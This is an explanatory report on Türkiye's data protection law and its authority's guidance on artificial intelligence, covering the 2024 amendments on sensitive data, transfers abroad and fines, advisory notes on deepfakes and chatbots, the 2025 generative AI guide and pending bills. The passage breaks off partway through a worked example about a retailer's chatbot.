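# Türkiye's data protection authority (KVKK) and its guidance on artificial intelligence

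## What is the KVKK, and what did the 2024 amendments to its law change?

The Personal Data Protection Authority (Kişisel Verileri Koruma Kurumu, KVKK) is the public body that supervises data protection in Türkiye. It applies Law No. 6698, the *Personal Data Protection Law* (2016), which took effect on 7 April 2016 and which parliament amended in 2024. People in Türkiye use "KVKK" for both the Authority and the Law. The country has no statute on artificial intelligence (AI), so the binding rules for an AI system that handles personal data come largely from the Law. The Authority's president, Faruk Bilir, said in November 2026 that Türkiye needs legislation specific to AI, according to Haberler's *KVKK Başkanı Bilir, Türkiye'de yapay zekaya özgü kanun gerektiğini söyledi* (2026).

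The Authority's decision-making body is the Board, which also opens investigations and imposes fines. Parliament elects five of its nine members and the President of the Republic elects four, all for renewable four-year terms. The Law forbids anyone to give the Board instructions or even suggestions about its work, but it also attaches the Authority to a minister whom the President designates. Most of the Board's work is handling complaints. In Haberler's *KVKK Başkanı Bilir, CİMER dahil 72 bin 500 başvurunun 69 binini karara* (2026), Bilir put the total since 2017 at 72,500 applications, of which the Authority had concluded about 69,000. The law firm Gün + Partners' *Data Protection and Privacy in Türkiye* (2026) counts 12,512 new reports and complaints in 2025, and adds that the Authority rejected the vast majority of those it concluded because they missed a procedural requirement or fell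 outside the Law.

### The rules that an AI system meets

Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) explains that the Law is based on the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive, not its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The text is short and general. Its core articles have no special rule for AI, but its definitions are broad enough to cover it. "Personal data" means any information about an identifiable living person, and "processing" covers almost anything done with that data, including collection, storage, alteration and transfer. A training set, a user's prompt and a chat log all fall under the Law if they concern identifiable people.

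Most duties rest on the data controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A data processor processes data on the controller's behalf. Under the general principles in Article 4, processing must be lawful and fair, and the data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The purpose must be specified, explicit and legitimate. The controller may use only data that are relevant and proportionate to that purpose, and may keep them only as long as the purpose or the legislation requires.

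Article 5 then requires a legal basis. The controller needs the explicit consent of the data subject (the person the data concern) except in seven listed situations. Four of these matter most to a company that offers an AI service: the processing is necessary for a contract with the person, a legal obligation requires it, the person has made the data public, or the controller has a legitimate interest that does not override the person's fundamental rights. Article 6 sets stricter conditions for special categories of data, including health, religion, ethnic origin, criminal convictions and biometric data. Article 9 governs transfers abroad, which concern any Turkish user of a model that runs on foreign servers.

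Article 10 obliges the controller, when it obtains people's data, to tell them its identity, its purpose, the recipients, the method and legal basis of collection, and their rights. One of those rights, in Article 11(1)(g), is to object to an adverse result that comes from the analysis of data solely by automated systems. The person must first object to the controller, which has thirty days to answer. The person can complain to the Board only if the controller refuses, answers inadequately or does not answer in time.

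The security duty in Article 12 requires technical and organisational measures against unlawful processing as well as unlawful access. Article 18 originally set fines for four offences: failure to inform, failure of security, disobedience to the Board, and failure to register in the public Data Controllers' Registry. It contains no separate fine for processing data without a legal basis or against the principles of Article 4. Such a fine has to be based on Article 12, on the reasoning that a controller which processes data unlawfully has failed to prevent unlawful processing. In its Viennalife decision, published in June 2026, the Constitutional Court found that a fine imposed on this basis violated the principle of legality.

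### What force each instrument has

The Authority communicates with companies in several forms, which differ greatly in how binding they are. An individual decision binds the controller it addresses. When the Board finds a breach, either after a complaint or in an investigation it opened on its own initiative, Article 15 requires it to order the controller to fix the problem. The controller must comply without delay, and within thirty days at the latest, or face a fine. If the breach is clear and the damage would be hard or impossible to repair, the Board can stop the data processing or the transfer of data abroad.

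A principle decision sets a rule for a whole practice. Under Article 15(6), the Board issues one when it finds that a breach is widespread, and publishes it in the Official Gazette. The provision on fines for disobedience refers to Article 15 decisions in general, so it seems to cover principle decisions as well as orders to a single company. Gün + Partners describe several principle decisions, including one from December 2025 that told hotels to stop photocopying guests' identity cards and destroy the copies they held, and one from April 2026 that restricted the use of biometric data to track employees' working time. A July 2026 decision limits the personal data that public bodies may put online with exam results, draws and appointments, as Akgün (2026) reports in *Resmi Gazete’de yayımlandı! Kamu kurumlarında kişisel veri dönemi değişiyor*.

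Public announcements and guides carry less weight. The Authority uses announcements to explain how it interprets the Law or to disclose an investigation, as it did with Google Assistant and the chatbot Grok. Guides, including the 2025 guideline on generative AI, fit the Authority's general task under Article 20 of making evaluations and recommendations. Article 18 sets no fine for ignoring either. A company that departs from a guide still takes a risk, because the Authority that wrote it also decides whether the company has broken the article the guide is based on.

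### Special categories after 2024

Parliament changed three articles of the Law (6, 9 and 18) through Law No. 7499, an omnibus act that mainly concerned criminal procedure. The Official Gazette published it on 12 March 2024, and the changes took effect on 1 June. Bilir gave the reasons in an interview in the Authority's bulletin, *Kişisel Verilerin Korunması Kanunu’nda Yapılan Değişiklikler*: the EU had replaced the directive the Law was based on only two years after the Law came into force, technology had advanced, and practice had shown where the old rules did not work.

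The old Article 6 divided special categories of personal data into two groups. For most of them, such as ethnic origin, religion or biometric data, a controller needed either explicit consent or a statute that provided for the processing. For data on health and sexual life, a statute was not enough. Without consent, only people under a duty of confidentiality or authorised institutions could process such data, and only for purposes such as public health, diagnosis, treatment and the planning of health services. This affected employers most, because they had a legal duty to handle employees' health data, yet the Law led them to rely on consent that, as Gün + Partners note, often lacked a sound practical or legal basis.

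The new Article 6 keeps the ban as the general rule and drops the split. Any of eight conditions now lifts the ban for every special category:

- the person has given explicit consent;
- a law expressly provides for the processing;
- it is necessary to protect someone's life or physical integrity, and the person cannot give valid consent;
- the person has made the data public, and the use is consistent with the intention behind that publication;
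- it is necessary to establish, exercise or protect a right;
- it is necessary for public health or medical care, and those who process the data are competent institutions or owe a duty of confidentiality;
- it is necessary to meet legal obligations in employment, workplace safety, social security or social assistance;
- a non-profit body such as a foundation, association or union processes data on its own members and regular contacts, within its field and without disclosure to outsiders.

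As an example of the third condition, Bilir says a hospital may now process an unconscious patient's blood group and past illnesses to save the patient's life.

The conditions missing from Article 6 matter as much to AI developers as the ones added to it. Article 6 does not include legitimate interest, which Article 5 accepts for ordinary data, or the performance of a contract. Its condition on public data is also stricter than the one in Article 5, which requires only that the person made the data public. If someone describes an illness on an open forum, a company that wants to reuse the post must consider what the writer intended by posting it. Consent is not a safe fallback either, because the Authority's 2025 guide on special categories places it on the same level as the other conditions and advises controllers not to ask for it when another condition already applies.

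### Transfers abroad after 2024

Under the old Article 9, a controller could send data abroad with the person's explicit consent. Without consent, the controller needed another legal basis and either a destination that the Board had declared adequate or a written undertaking from both parties with the Board's permission. The Board never drew up the list of adequate countries, so in practice controllers had to rely on consent, which is awkward for a company with thousands of customers and a foreign cloud provider. The legal database DataGuidance concluded that a compliant transfer was "nearly impossible".

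The new article has three tiers, and a company may move to the next only when the one before it is unavailable. The first is an adequacy decision, which the Board can issue for a country, a sector within a country or an international organisation, and must review at least every four years. The first criterion is reciprocity, meaning how freely data can flow from the other side to Türkiye. Gün + Partners report no adequacy decision in their account of the regime up to mid-2026, so most companies have to start at the second tier.

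There the parties need one of the usual legal bases, a destination where people can enforce their rights, and an appropriate safeguard. The Law offers four safeguards:

- an agreement between public bodies, with the Board's permission;
- binding corporate rules, a data protection code for a group of companies, with the Board's approval;
- a standard contract, whose text the Board has fixed and which exporter and importer sign unaltered;
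- a written undertaking, with the Board's permission.

Only the standard contract can be used without prior approval. The exporter, whether controller or processor, must notify the Authority within five business days of signature.

The third tier covers occasional transfers. Its grounds include explicit consent after a warning about the risks, necessity for a contract with the person, and an overriding public interest. Consent, once the main route, has become an exception. According to a summary of the July 2024 transfer regulation on Mondaq, occasional transfers are irregular, happen once or a few times, and fall outside the ordinary course of business. The Authority issued a transfer guide on 2 January 2025, according to CMS's *Türkiye’s personal data protection overhaul*. The consultancy EY says the guide emphasizes the last condition, so transfers in the ordinary course of business do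 not count as occasional, however few they are. A Turkish company that routinely passes its customers' messages to a chatbot provider abroad therefore seems unable to rely on a consent box and would need a standard contract or another safeguard.

Parliament kept the old consent rule valid alongside the new one for a short transition period, until 1 September 2024. Gün + Partners give figures from the Authority's annual report for 2025, the first full year of the new system. Companies notified 2,497 standard contracts. Ninety applicants asked the Board to authorise an undertaking; it authorised 13, refused 76 and was still reviewing one at the end of the year. Since the Board authorised only about one in seven, it is understandable that companies prefer standard contracts, which need no permission. The first approval of binding corporate rules came on 20 May 2026, almost two years after the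 amended article took effect.

Contracts filed under the lighter route also receive less scrutiny. The Authority opened investigations on its own initiative into 70 of the notified contracts, fewer than 3% of the total, and concluded 21 of them. Three ended in fines totalling 150,000 Turkish lira (TRY), mostly for late notification and other procedural faults. These figures are evidence that companies file the paperwork, but they provide little information about what happens to the data after it arrives.

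### Fines and appeals after 2024

The amended Article 18 adds a fifth offence, failure to notify a standard contract in time, for which the text of the Law sets a fine of TRY 50,000 to 1,000,000. It is the only one of the five fines that can be imposed on a processor. The controller pays the other four, even when a processor's fault caused the breach.

The fines, set in lira, rise each year under the Misdemeanours Law, as Gen Temizer's *2026 Yılında KVKK Kapsamındaki İdari Para Cezası Tutarları Güncellendi* (2026) explains. The maximum rose from TRY 1,000,000 in 2016 to TRY 17,092,242 in 2026. The minimum fine for disobeying a Board decision in 2026 was TRY 427,263, according to SearchInform's *KVKK 2026 Updates* (2026). Public bodies are not fined. If a ministry breaks the Law, for example, the Board notifies it, and the officials responsible face disciplinary proceedings.

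The amendments also changed where companies challenge fines. Until June 2024, they went to a criminal judgeship of peace, a single-judge court within the criminal system. New challenges go to the administrative courts, which ordinarily review the acts of public bodies. The criminal judgeships kept the cases already before them on 1 June 2024.

The Constitutional Court later rejected every request to annul several of the new provisions, according to EY's review of digital law in 2025. The applicants had argued, among other things, that the fine for a late standard contract was too low to deter anyone, and that the Law set no clear limits on the Board's power to permit transfers that would seriously harm the interests of Türkiye or of the person concerned.

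### What still separates the Law from the GDPR

The new Article 9 and much of the new Article 6 follow the GDPR closely, but the rest of the Law still has the outline of the 1995 directive. The GDPR requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, such as large-scale profiling. The assessment takes place while the system's designers can still change it. The Law's chapter on obligations contains no such duty. The closest provision is Article 12(3), which requires controllers to audit their own compliance, but an audit examines processing that is already running.

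The Law also does not provide for data protection officers. Under the GDPR, public bodies and companies whose core business involves large-scale monitoring or sensitive data must appoint one, an independent expert who advises management and deals with the regulator. The Law provides only for a "representative" of the controller, who serves as a contact for the registry and data subjects but has no supervisory duties.

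The comparison is less one-sided on automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception for contract or consent permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention and contest the outcome. The controller must also give meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 11(1)(g) of the Law sets a lower threshold, because it lets people object to any adverse result, however minor. But they can object only after the result has occurred, and the article does not say what the controller must do with the objection. It contains no right to a human reviewer, and Article 10 does not list the logic of an automated system among the things a controller must disclose. If a bank's model turns down a loan applicant, the applicant can object,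 but the bank may reject the objection with reasons. Both texts use the word "solely", so it is arguable whether either applies when an employee signs off on the machine's result.

The Law differs most from the GDPR in its fines. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Law's ceiling is a fixed sum, roughly €310,000 at the exchange rate of early December 2026, which is small for a global AI developer. Within that limit, the Board takes a company's size into account. Gün + Partners write that fines for registry offences move towards the ceiling as the company's total assets grow.

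### The draft revision of 2026

The Law is due to be revised again, largely because Türkiye wants visa-free travel to the EU for its citizens. Türkiye and the EU have been negotiating this since 2013, and Türkiye has met 66 of the 72 benchmarks. One of the remaining six is aligning the Law with European standards. Others concern counterterrorism legislation and an agreement with Europol, the EU police agency. Under the presidential programme, the government had planned to align the Law with the GDPR in 2026 (Gen Temizer, 2025).

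In August 2026 Vice President Cevdet Yılmaz said that a scientific committee had reviewed the data protection legislation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *VP: Türkiye works to meet EU visa criteria*. By mid-October a revised draft was in technical consultations with the European Commission, the same paper reported in *Türkiye moves to revise data protection legislation in EU visa liberalization push* (2026). The two sides met on 23 October. Technical work on the points from that meeting was still going on a month later, according to DHA's *Türkiye'den Schengen vizesi için son 6 adım*, which also reports an expectation that progress on data protection would open the way to the Europol agreement.

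Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye to submit visa liberalization draft to parliament* reported that Foreign Minister Hakan Fidan told a parliamentary committee on 19 November that the final draft was nearly complete and would go to parliament after the budget debates. Haber Vitrini's *Vize serbestisi için yasal düzenlemeler Meclis’e geliyor* (2026) reported that his deputy, Musa Kulaklıkaya, said in early December that the legislation was in its last stage. That leaves very little time for a vote in 2026. The next high-level EU–Türkiye meeting on migration and security is due in Brussels on 7 January 2027, according to Turktime's *AB'den vize serbestisi açıklaması*.

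This government draft is separate from a bill of 9 January 2026 on platform liability for AI-generated content, which CMS's *Türkiye proposes amendment to data protection law introducing platform liability* describes. Officials say the draft aims to align the law with Europe, but they have not disclosed which articles it changes. It is therefore not yet publicly known whether it introduces impact assessments, a stronger right against automated decisions or fines tied to turnover. Pressure over fines also comes from within Türkiye, since Gün + Partners expect the Viennalife decision to speed up a more detailed definition of the offences.

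## What did the Authority advise on AI, deepfakes and chatbots from 2021 to 2024?

The Authority published its first document on AI, the *Recommendations on the Protection of Personal Data in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It then published two information notes for the public, one on deepfakes in January 2024 and one on chatbots in November 2024. All three documents are advisory, and the Law sets no fine for ignoring them.

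### The 2021 recommendations

The recommendations address four groups, according to White & Case's *The Recommendations Regarding Data Protection in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers create content or applications for AI systems, manufacturers produce their software and hardware, and service providers offer products or services that use these systems. The Authority did not define the fourth group, decision-makers. White & Case take the term to mean legislators and policymakers, while CottGroup's *Recommendations on the Protection of Personal Data* (2025) also applies it to managers who decide to use AI in their organisations.

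The Law places duties on controllers and processors and does not use these categories. A company that writes AI software but never handles personal data may therefore have no duties under the Law, but the recommendations still cover it.

The general part is for everyone who works on AI. It starts from human dignity and fundamental rights, repeats the principles of the Law, and states that people should have control over the processing of their data. Its concrete requests are to:

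- carry out a privacy impact assessment if a project seems to pose a high risk to personal data;
- set up a data protection compliance programme for each project;
- decide at the start who is a controller and who is a processor;
- follow the stricter rules for special categories of data;
- anonymise the data if the project can reach the same result without personal data.

Under the Law, data are anonymous only if nobody can link them to a person, even by matching them with other data. A developer that only removes the names from a training set may therefore still hold personal data. On 11 February 2025, Bilir told a parliamentary committee on AI that large technology companies describe the data in their systems as anonymous, but that work in the EU casts doubt on whether complete anonymity exists (TBMM, *Tutanak Dergisi*, 2025). To illustrate how the Authority judges necessity, he said it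 considers it disproportionate for a gym to take fingerprints at the door, because an entry card, even one without a name on it, would serve the same purpose.

The part for developers, manufacturers and service providers is more detailed. They should prevent discrimination at every stage of processing, use as little data as possible, keep checking the model's accuracy and consult impartial experts. They should also consider the harm an algorithm can do outside the context it was designed for. A model that predicts which customers will repay a loan, for example, may be poor at predicting which job applicants will make good employees.

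In this part, the Authority also asks that the finished product let users stop the processing and allow their data to be deleted, destroyed or anonymised. Users should have alternatives that interfere less with their rights, and they should know why and how the system processes their data and what may result. People should be able to object to technologies that affect their opinions or personal development, which seems to include social media recommendation systems. Developers should design products so that no one faces a significant decision based solely on automated processing, without regard to that person's own views.

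The Authority advises decision-makers to adopt risk assessment procedures and draw up an "application matrix" that sorts uses of AI by sector, application, hardware and software. It also recommends codes of conduct and certification. Decision-makers should define the role of human intervention in decisions and protect people's freedom not to rely on an AI system's recommendation. They should consult the supervisory authorities if an application could interfere with people's rights, and the regulators for privacy, consumer protection, competition and discrimination should work together. The remaining advice concerns public debate, research into the social and psychological effects of AI, digital literacy, and privacy training for developers.

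### Sources of the recommendations

Chambers' *Turkish Data Protection Authority's Approach in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* lists three international texts from 2019 that the Authority drew on: the Council of Europe's guidelines on AI and data protection, the OECD's recommendation on AI, and the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI.

The Council of Europe's guidelines were clearly the main model. They have the same three parts, and the last is for "legislators and policy makers", which supports White & Case's reading of "decision-makers". Many of the recommendations also match closely, including the warning about algorithms used out of context, risk assessments involving affected groups, the right to object to technologies that influence opinions, and consultation with supervisory authorities.

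The Council of Europe's original text gives the freedom to distrust an AI system to human decision-makers, such as an official who receives a system's recommendation on a benefit claim. The concern is that officials will defer to the system because they are afraid to challenge it. White & Case and CottGroup both describe it as a freedom of individuals in general. The original version is easier to put into practice because an employer can make a rule that protects staff who overrule the system.

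The OECD's influence is most visible in the advice to decision-makers. In its recommendation, the OECD asks governments to foster a digital ecosystem for AI, including mechanisms for sharing data safely, fairly, legally and ethically. CottGroup's summary of the Turkish text includes nearly the same request, along with a preference for open-source infrastructure. The EU guidelines are harder to match with particular sentences. Their themes of human oversight, transparency, non-discrimination and accountability appear throughout the Turkish recommendations, but the other two texts share them.

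### What goes beyond the Law

Some of the advice restates duties that controllers already had. Other requests have no equivalent in the Law, or only a weaker one.

| Request in the recommendations | Position under the Law |
|---|---|
| Specific purpose, proportionate and accurate data | Same duty (Article 4) |
| Stricter rules for special categories | Same duty (Article 6) |
| Deletion, destruction or anonymisation | Same duty once the reasons for processing no longer exist (Article 7) |
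| Information on reasons, methods and possible results | Partly the same (Article 10), but no duty to explain possible results |
| Privacy impact assessment where risk is high | No such duty |
| A way for users to stop the processing | No general right, though the Board can halt processing in serious cases |
| No significant decision by automated means alone | Only a right to object to an adverse result afterwards |
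| Objection to technologies that influence opinions | No specific right |
| Less intrusive alternatives for users | No specific duty |

Bilir's interpretation of the Law on automated decisions narrows the gap. He told the committee that "solely" automated means that no human intervenes, and that the right to object requires human intervention. He also preferred to read the provision as a right to object to any result, because people can disagree about whether a result is adverse. The article's wording is narrower, so a court might not accept this reading.

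A June 2024 bill would make some of the advice binding. According to Morrison Foerster, those who develop or use AI would have to assess its risks, and high-risk systems would also have to be registered and checked against the rules. Bilir called for a separate AI law at the February 2025 hearing.

### Did the text change in 2025?

Law firms and consultancies give several dates in 2025 for the recommendations, which makes it look as if the Authority revised them. Morrison Foerster lists an update on 11 July. Gün + Partners' *Recommendations by the Turkish Personal Data Protection Authority* mentions social media posts on 11 February and 11 July. CottGroup describes an April 2025 guide, number 76 in the Authority's publications.

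The posts appear to repeat the substance of the 2021 recommendations. Gün + Partners list fourteen points from the July post, and White & Case's 2021 summary contains nearly all of them. It lacks explicit calls for a precautionary approach and for cooperation with universities, but both are in the Council of Europe's 2019 guidelines, so White & Case probably left them out for brevity. The February post coincided with the committee hearing, where Bilir presented the recommendations as a document from 2021. The Authority therefore seems to have republished and publicised its old advice, and it dealt with generative AI in a separate guide later in 2025.

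### The deepfake note of January 2024

The Authority published its *Deepfake Information Note* on 19 January 2024. According to Erdem & Erdem's *Deepfake Information Note by Turkish Personal Data Protection Authority*, the note defines a deepfake as the use of AI with photos, video or sound to realistically imitate or alter a person's face, gestures and voice. The technique mixes one set of personal data with another, so a face-swapped video can involve both the person whose face appears and the person whose body does.

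Under this definition, the Law covers deepfakes, because a recognisable face or voice is information about an identifiable person even if the scene never took place. The Law protects only the living, so a fake video of a dead singer would not breach it unless the video also used a living person's data. But Bilir told the committee that the Civil Code and the rules on patients' rights offer the dead some protection.

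The note covers harms such as financial damage, cyberbullying and fraud, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Data Protection Authority Guidelines on Deepfakes*. It also gives advice on protection and lists possible signs of a fake, such as unnatural eye movements, odd facial expressions and an unnaturally smooth appearance.

These signs are defects in the way a program generates a face, so they become less useful as the programs improve. Image and video generators have become much better since the Authority listed the signs in January 2024. Even a visible defect proves little, because a beauty filter or heavy compression can also smooth a real face. Finding no defect is even weaker evidence that a video is real. Visual signs are also useless against a cloned voice on the telephone. Someone who receives an urgent request for money is safer calling the supposed requester back on a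 known number, which works however good the fake is.

Bilir told the committee that the note was purely informative. It creates no new procedure for victims, who have to rely on their existing rights. They can ask the controller to delete the fake video and complain to the Board if it refuses, but other users may copy the video in the meantime.

### The chatbot note of November 2024

The chatbot note, dated 8 November 2024, uses ChatGPT as its main example. It also mentions Google's Gemini, Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri, according to Mondaq's *The Implications of Chatbots on Personal Data*. The Authority defines a chatbot as software that tries to simulate a conversation with the user and carries out the user's instructions (Ünlü, 2024, *Information Note on Chatbots such as ChatGPT Published*). Because the definition depends on what the software does, not how it works, it includes voice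 assistants older than today's language models.

Chatbots need large amounts of data to improve, and they may process users' names, contact details and other information. The note covers transparency, the protection of minors and the risk that users share too much. Oversharing is a particular problem because people type freely in a conversation and may reveal information about someone else. An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot, for example, discloses the data of a customer who has not agreed to it and may never find out.

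The note contains advice for both developers and users. Developers must follow the Law and should align their products with international standards, according to Moroğlu Arseven's *Information Note on Chatbots (e.g., ChatGPT) Released*. The Authority gave users more practical advice in a February 2025 notice on generative AI, summarised in EY's *Yapay Zekâ* (2025). It advised them not to enter names, addresses, telephone numbers or identity details, to use anonymous and general wording, and to pay attention to how the system collects and stores data. These steps reduce the risk but do not remove it, because a phrase such as "the only paediatrician in our town" identifies one person without naming them.

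The Law behind the advice on minors sets no age at which children can consent to data processing on their own. In August 2026 the government was preparing a regulation to introduce such a "digital consent age", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *New regulation to introduce ‘digital consent age’ for children’s data*. Until it takes effect, chatbot providers in Türkiye have no statutory age to design their checks around.

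### The bill of January 2026 on AI-generated content

The deepfake note leaves much of the responsibility to viewers and victims. A bill to amend the Law (No. 2/3465) would place responsibility on platforms instead. It reached parliament on 8 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Law No. 6698 on protection of personal data*, or on 9 January according to CMS's *Türkiye proposes amendment to data protection law*.

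The bill would add a paragraph to Article 18, which covers fines. A social media service or digital platform that lets people share AI-generated audio, images or text without the consent of the person concerned would pay 5% of its turnover from the previous financial year. The fine would apply separately to each item, so twenty items could cost a platform a full year's turnover. That would be harsher than the GDPR's 4% and very different from the fixed sums in the Law.

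CMS expect that platforms would have to prevent or restrict such content without waiting for complaints. This would be difficult in practice, because a platform would have to recognise that AI made an item, identify the person concerned and find out whether that person had consented. The bill also covers text, so it could apply to an AI-written satire of a politician as well as to a fake intimate video. Its preamble states that it does not restrict freedom of expression, but a platform that faces a 5% fine for each mistake would have a strong incentive to remove lawful posts too.

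People who make or spread deepfakes can already face criminal charges. *Kişisel Verilerin Korunması Kanunu Kapsamında Kişisel Verilere Yönelik İhlallere Karşı* (2024) explains that Article 17 of the Law refers to Articles 135 to 140 of the Criminal Code. Article 135 covers unlawfully recording personal data, and Article 136 covers unlawfully obtaining it or giving it to others. Bilir told the committee that the Authority went to prosecutors about a program that let users enter a national identity number and see the identities of everyone in the same household. The authorities banned the program and arrested people in connection with it.

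These offences fit deepfakes less neatly than they fit that program, which disclosed real records, because a deepfake shows something that never happened. In *Adalet Bakanlığı devrede! Sahte görüntüye gerçek ceza yolda* (Erdoğan, 2026), the lawyer Oğuz Demir argues that making a fake image or recording of someone without consent should itself be an offence, even before it is used in another crime. Victims may also have a civil claim, since a fake can violate a person's right to their own image and voice, which is the subject of *Yapay Zekâ Tabanlı Sahte Dijital İçeriklerle (Deepfake) Görüntü ve Ses Üzerindeki Hakkın* (Özgül, 2026).

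Another bill, dated 7 November 2025, has eleven articles and would amend the Criminal Code and several other laws, and would define AI systems in Law No. 5651 on internet publications, according to Gide's *Draft Law on Measures Concerning AI-Generated Content*. A bill of 5 December 2025 would require content providers to label AI-generated material. Providers who fail to do so could be prosecuted under Article 217/A of the Criminal Code, which punishes the public spread of misleading information, according to CMS. Labelling would not solve the problem the January bill addresses, because a labelled fake intimate video still violates the person's privacy.

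Digital Policy Alert lists the January bill as under deliberation and records no step after its introduction. In November 2026 the Justice Ministry was considering its own rules against deepfakes, including mandatory labels, for its 13th Judicial Reform Package, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye considers labeling requirements for AI-generated content*.

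## How does the Authority apply the law to generative AI?

On 24 November 2025 the Authority published the guide *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Protection of Personal Data (in 15 Questions)*. The guide creates no new duties. Gürkaynak, Yıldız Özgökçen and colleagues explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Personal Data Protection Guidelines* that the Authority interprets the Law's existing principles for each stage of a system's life, and does not accept novelty or technical complexity as an excuse. The guide also covers companies that only use someone else's model, if they decide why and how the tool processes personal data.

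### From data collection to retraining

*Navigating Generative Artificial Intelligence And Personal Data Protection In Türkiye* (Ceyhan, 2026) sets out the stages of generative AI development the Authority distinguishes. A developer defines the model's purpose, collects and prepares data, trains and fine-tunes the model, evaluates it, and then deploys it and uses feedback to improve it. Personal data can enter at almost any stage. The Law applies even if the developer did not want the data and processes them only incidentally.

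Training data come from the open web, users' prompts, other companies' datasets and the developer's own databases. Developers often gather web data by scraping, or copying pages automatically. The Authority holds that public data still need a legal basis. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the guide allows legitimate interest as the basis for scraping, but under strict conditions. The developer has to weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned, considering that the data were public and whether training is compatible with the data's original purpose. Article 5 has a separate ground for data that people have made public themselves, but it does not cover what a neighbour or a newspaper published about them.

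Special categories of data are a harder problem, because Article 6 does not include legitimate interest as a legal basis for processing them. The developer would have to show, for example, that each person published the data intending to allow this use, and nobody can check that for millions of forum posts. Chambers reports that the Authority wants developers to limit such data to what is strictly necessary and protect them with stronger safeguards, because these data increase the risk of discrimination. However, safeguards do not provide a legal basis. The practical solution is to filter out these data before training, but any filter will miss some of them.

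Mondaq's *Guide on Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Protection of Personal Data* explains that developing a generative AI system, operating it and producing output can each be a separate process with its own legal basis. A shop that collected addresses to deliver parcels therefore cannot assume it may also train a model on them. Gürkaynak and colleagues write that the Authority warns against this "function creep", in which data collected for a limited purpose gradually end up in systems with broader purposes.

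The Authority doubts that people can give informed and free consent to the use of their data for training when nobody can predict what the model will later do, and it wants controllers to consider other grounds first. Gürkaynak and colleagues name contract and legitimate interest as the alternatives. Contract will rarely fit training, since a company can usually serve a customer without training a model on that customer's data. That leaves most developers with legitimate interest, or with consent where people's rights outweigh that interest.

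A controller that asks for consent has to explain more than usual. According to Chambers, this includes the nature of the system, whether the data will be used to develop or operate it, what the outputs are for, and whether they could reveal personal data to other people. If the consent is invalid, everything the controller did based on it may be unlawful, and the model will already have been trained on the data.

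After deployment, prompts can contain personal data, and outputs can contain it even if the prompt did not. For example, if a user asks who ran the pharmacy in a certain village, the model may produce a name that it learned in training. The Authority treats this as processing at the output stage. Using conversations to improve the model is an additional purpose of processing. If the controller relies on consent, it may need separate consents to train on what users upload and to reuse the outputs.

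### Anonymity, control and notice

The Law does not apply to anonymous data, so developers have a strong reason to describe their data as anonymous. Ceyhan reports that the Authority requires them to demonstrate anonymity by objective and technical criteria, and treats the data as personal until they do. It does this because of the risk of re-identification, which grows when a system combines large and varied datasets.

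Neither Ceyhan nor Chambers reports a specific test or an acceptable level of risk. One possible source of evidence is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Mondaq's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Personal Data Protection Guide Published* lists it among the Authority's recommendations for finding unknown risks early. Testers who extract a real telephone number have disproved the claim of anonymity, but if they extract nothing, they have shown only that their own attacks failed.

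The Authority decides who is the controller by looking at who actually has control, whatever the contract calls the parties. Otherwise a powerful developer could avoid most of its duties by calling itself a processor in its standard terms. According to Ceyhan, the main criteria are who chooses the categories and sources of data and who decides what the outputs are for. The same company can be a controller when it trains a model and a processor when it runs that model on a customer's instructions.

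This approach is difficult to apply to closed models, whose developers do not disclose the training data or how the models work. A company that deploys one may be unable to see what happens to the data it sends. The Authority therefore also considers how much information the deployer has and how much control the developer keeps. That seems fair to the deployer, which must still choose its supplier carefully. The Authority expects developers to tell deployers about the risks and limitations of their systems.

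Controllers must tell users when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot. In their notices, they should explain where the data came from, including any scraping, and how and why they process it. A notice works well for chatbot users, who see it before they type, but badly for people whose data a developer has scraped, because they have no reason to visit its website.

### Rights that are hard to exercise

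People keep all their rights under Article 11, including access, correction and erasure. The Authority expects controllers to provide effective ways to exercise these rights, during training as well. It advises controllers to record where data came from and to map or label it, so that they can find a person's data on request.

Labels can help engineers delete a person's data from a dataset, but they help much less with a finished model. *Generative AI and Data Subject Rights under Turkish Data Protection Law* describes a model as a software framework that embodies the rules and patterns learned during training. The model has no separate row for each person, so an engineer can't simply delete one. Chambers acknowledges that personal data in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, may be difficult to isolate or remove without affecting performance.

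A developer can delete the person's data from the training set, but the existing model stays the same until it is retrained. The developer can also block outputs that mention the person, but the information may remain in the model's parameters. Retraining from scratch is the most reliable method, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every request. Neither Chambers nor Gürkaynak and colleagues report a rule on which of these steps satisfies the Law. Correction is similarly difficult. If a model invents a criminal conviction for a real person, there may be no false record to correct because the model may only have a tendency to generate the false statement.

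The Authority goes somewhat further on automated decisions than the right to object in Article 11. Chambers read the guide to mean that the Authority expects human involvement in AI-supported decisions more generally, along with meaningful information about the system's logic and the possible consequences. The Authority acknowledges that fully explaining an algorithm may not be feasible, but it still rejects vague or generic statements.

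When users are children, the Authority expects controllers to collect only strictly necessary data and to design services for the user's age. Separate amendments to the law on internet publications now require social networks to verify age for users under 15 and to offer parental controls, but these duties do not seem to cover stand-alone chatbots.

The Authority advises developers to build in data protection from the start ("privacy by design") and to have systems process only the necessary data unless the user chooses otherwise ("privacy by default"). It also recommends synthetic data, regular software updates and data protection impact assessments. The Law still does not require these assessments, so a company that skips one breaks no specific article, but it will have less to show the Board if something goes wrong.

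### An example: a retailer's chatbot

Suppose a furniture retailer in Bursa offers a customer-service chatbot. The bot runs on an American company's model, on servers in the United States, and can access customers' orders.

The retailer is the controller for customer service, because it decides what the bot is for and which records it can read. The American company is a processor as long as it only follows the retailer's instructions. It is a separate controller for the original training of its model. If it also uses the retailer's chats to improve its own products, it becomes a controller for that use too, even if the contract calls it a processor.

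Each use of the chats needs its own legal basis:

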